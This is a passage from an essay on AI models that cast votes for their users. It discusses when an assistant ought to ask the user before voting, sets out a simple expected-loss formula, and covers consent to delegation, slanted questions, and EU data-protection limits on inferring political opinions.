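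The choice of subjects to ask about also matters. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a review of research on voting and representation, points out that the people who write a voting-advice questionnaire decide which disagreements count. Research on Smartvote, one such questionnaire, found that seemingly small design choices substantially changed its recommendations. Journalists and academics can inspect a public questionnaire. But if an assistant writes its own questions in millions of private conversations, a consistent slant could go unnoticed unless the company keeps records that outsiders can examine.

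It would help if the assistant quoted the measure's text and gave the main argument on each side before asking. This makes the question longer, but saving people time matters less than not pushing them towards one answer.

Some people will have no view until they are asked. If Zaller and Feldman are right, these people will answer from whatever comes to mind. If an answer is no better than a coin toss, *q* is 0.5 and, by the formula, the assistant shouldn't ask. But voting on the assistant's guess isn't obviously better, because a person without a settled view has no position for the guess to match.

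The assistant could instead offer to explain the measure, or ask whether the user would rather abstain. An opinion the user forms during the conversation is still theirs, and they may be glad to have thought about it. The assistant should record that the opinion was new, and give it less weight in later predictions than a view the user has raised repeatedly without prompting.

### Reasons to ask even when confident

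The rule so far counts only wrong votes as losses. But if an assistant correctly predicts that its user opposes a tax and votes no without permission, the user may still object, because the vote was theirs to cast or withhold.

A user can consent to delegation without approving every vote. For example, they might let the assistant vote freely on parks and libraries but require it to ask about taxes and policing. The permission should expire or come up for renewal periodically, because someone who agreed to delegate minor local votes may not have foreseen what would later appear on the ballot.

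Asking also gives people a chance to reconsider. An assistant that always votes as its user did in the past makes it less likely that they will notice a new argument or a change in their own circumstances. We can add this to the rule by letting *b* stand for the benefit of being consulted, apart from any mistake it prevents. If answers are always right, the assistant should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* + *b* > *c*

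At 95% confidence, with *L* = 10 and *c* = 1, the expected loss from a wrong vote is only 0.5, so the assistant should ask if *b*, the value the user places on being consulted, is more than 0.5. Some people would put *b* near zero for a vote on a DAO's software budget and very high for a vote on abortion. The assistant can't infer *b* from its confidence in how they would vote.

In the European Union, an assistant may legally need a person's permission before it guesses their politics. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian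 rule that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names, from which readers could infer sexual orientation, which Article 9 protects alongside political opinions. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, so a company probably could not defend a political profile by showing that its guesses were often wrong. Someone who agrees to let an assistant remember their recipes and work emails has not explicitly agreed to let it infer their politics.
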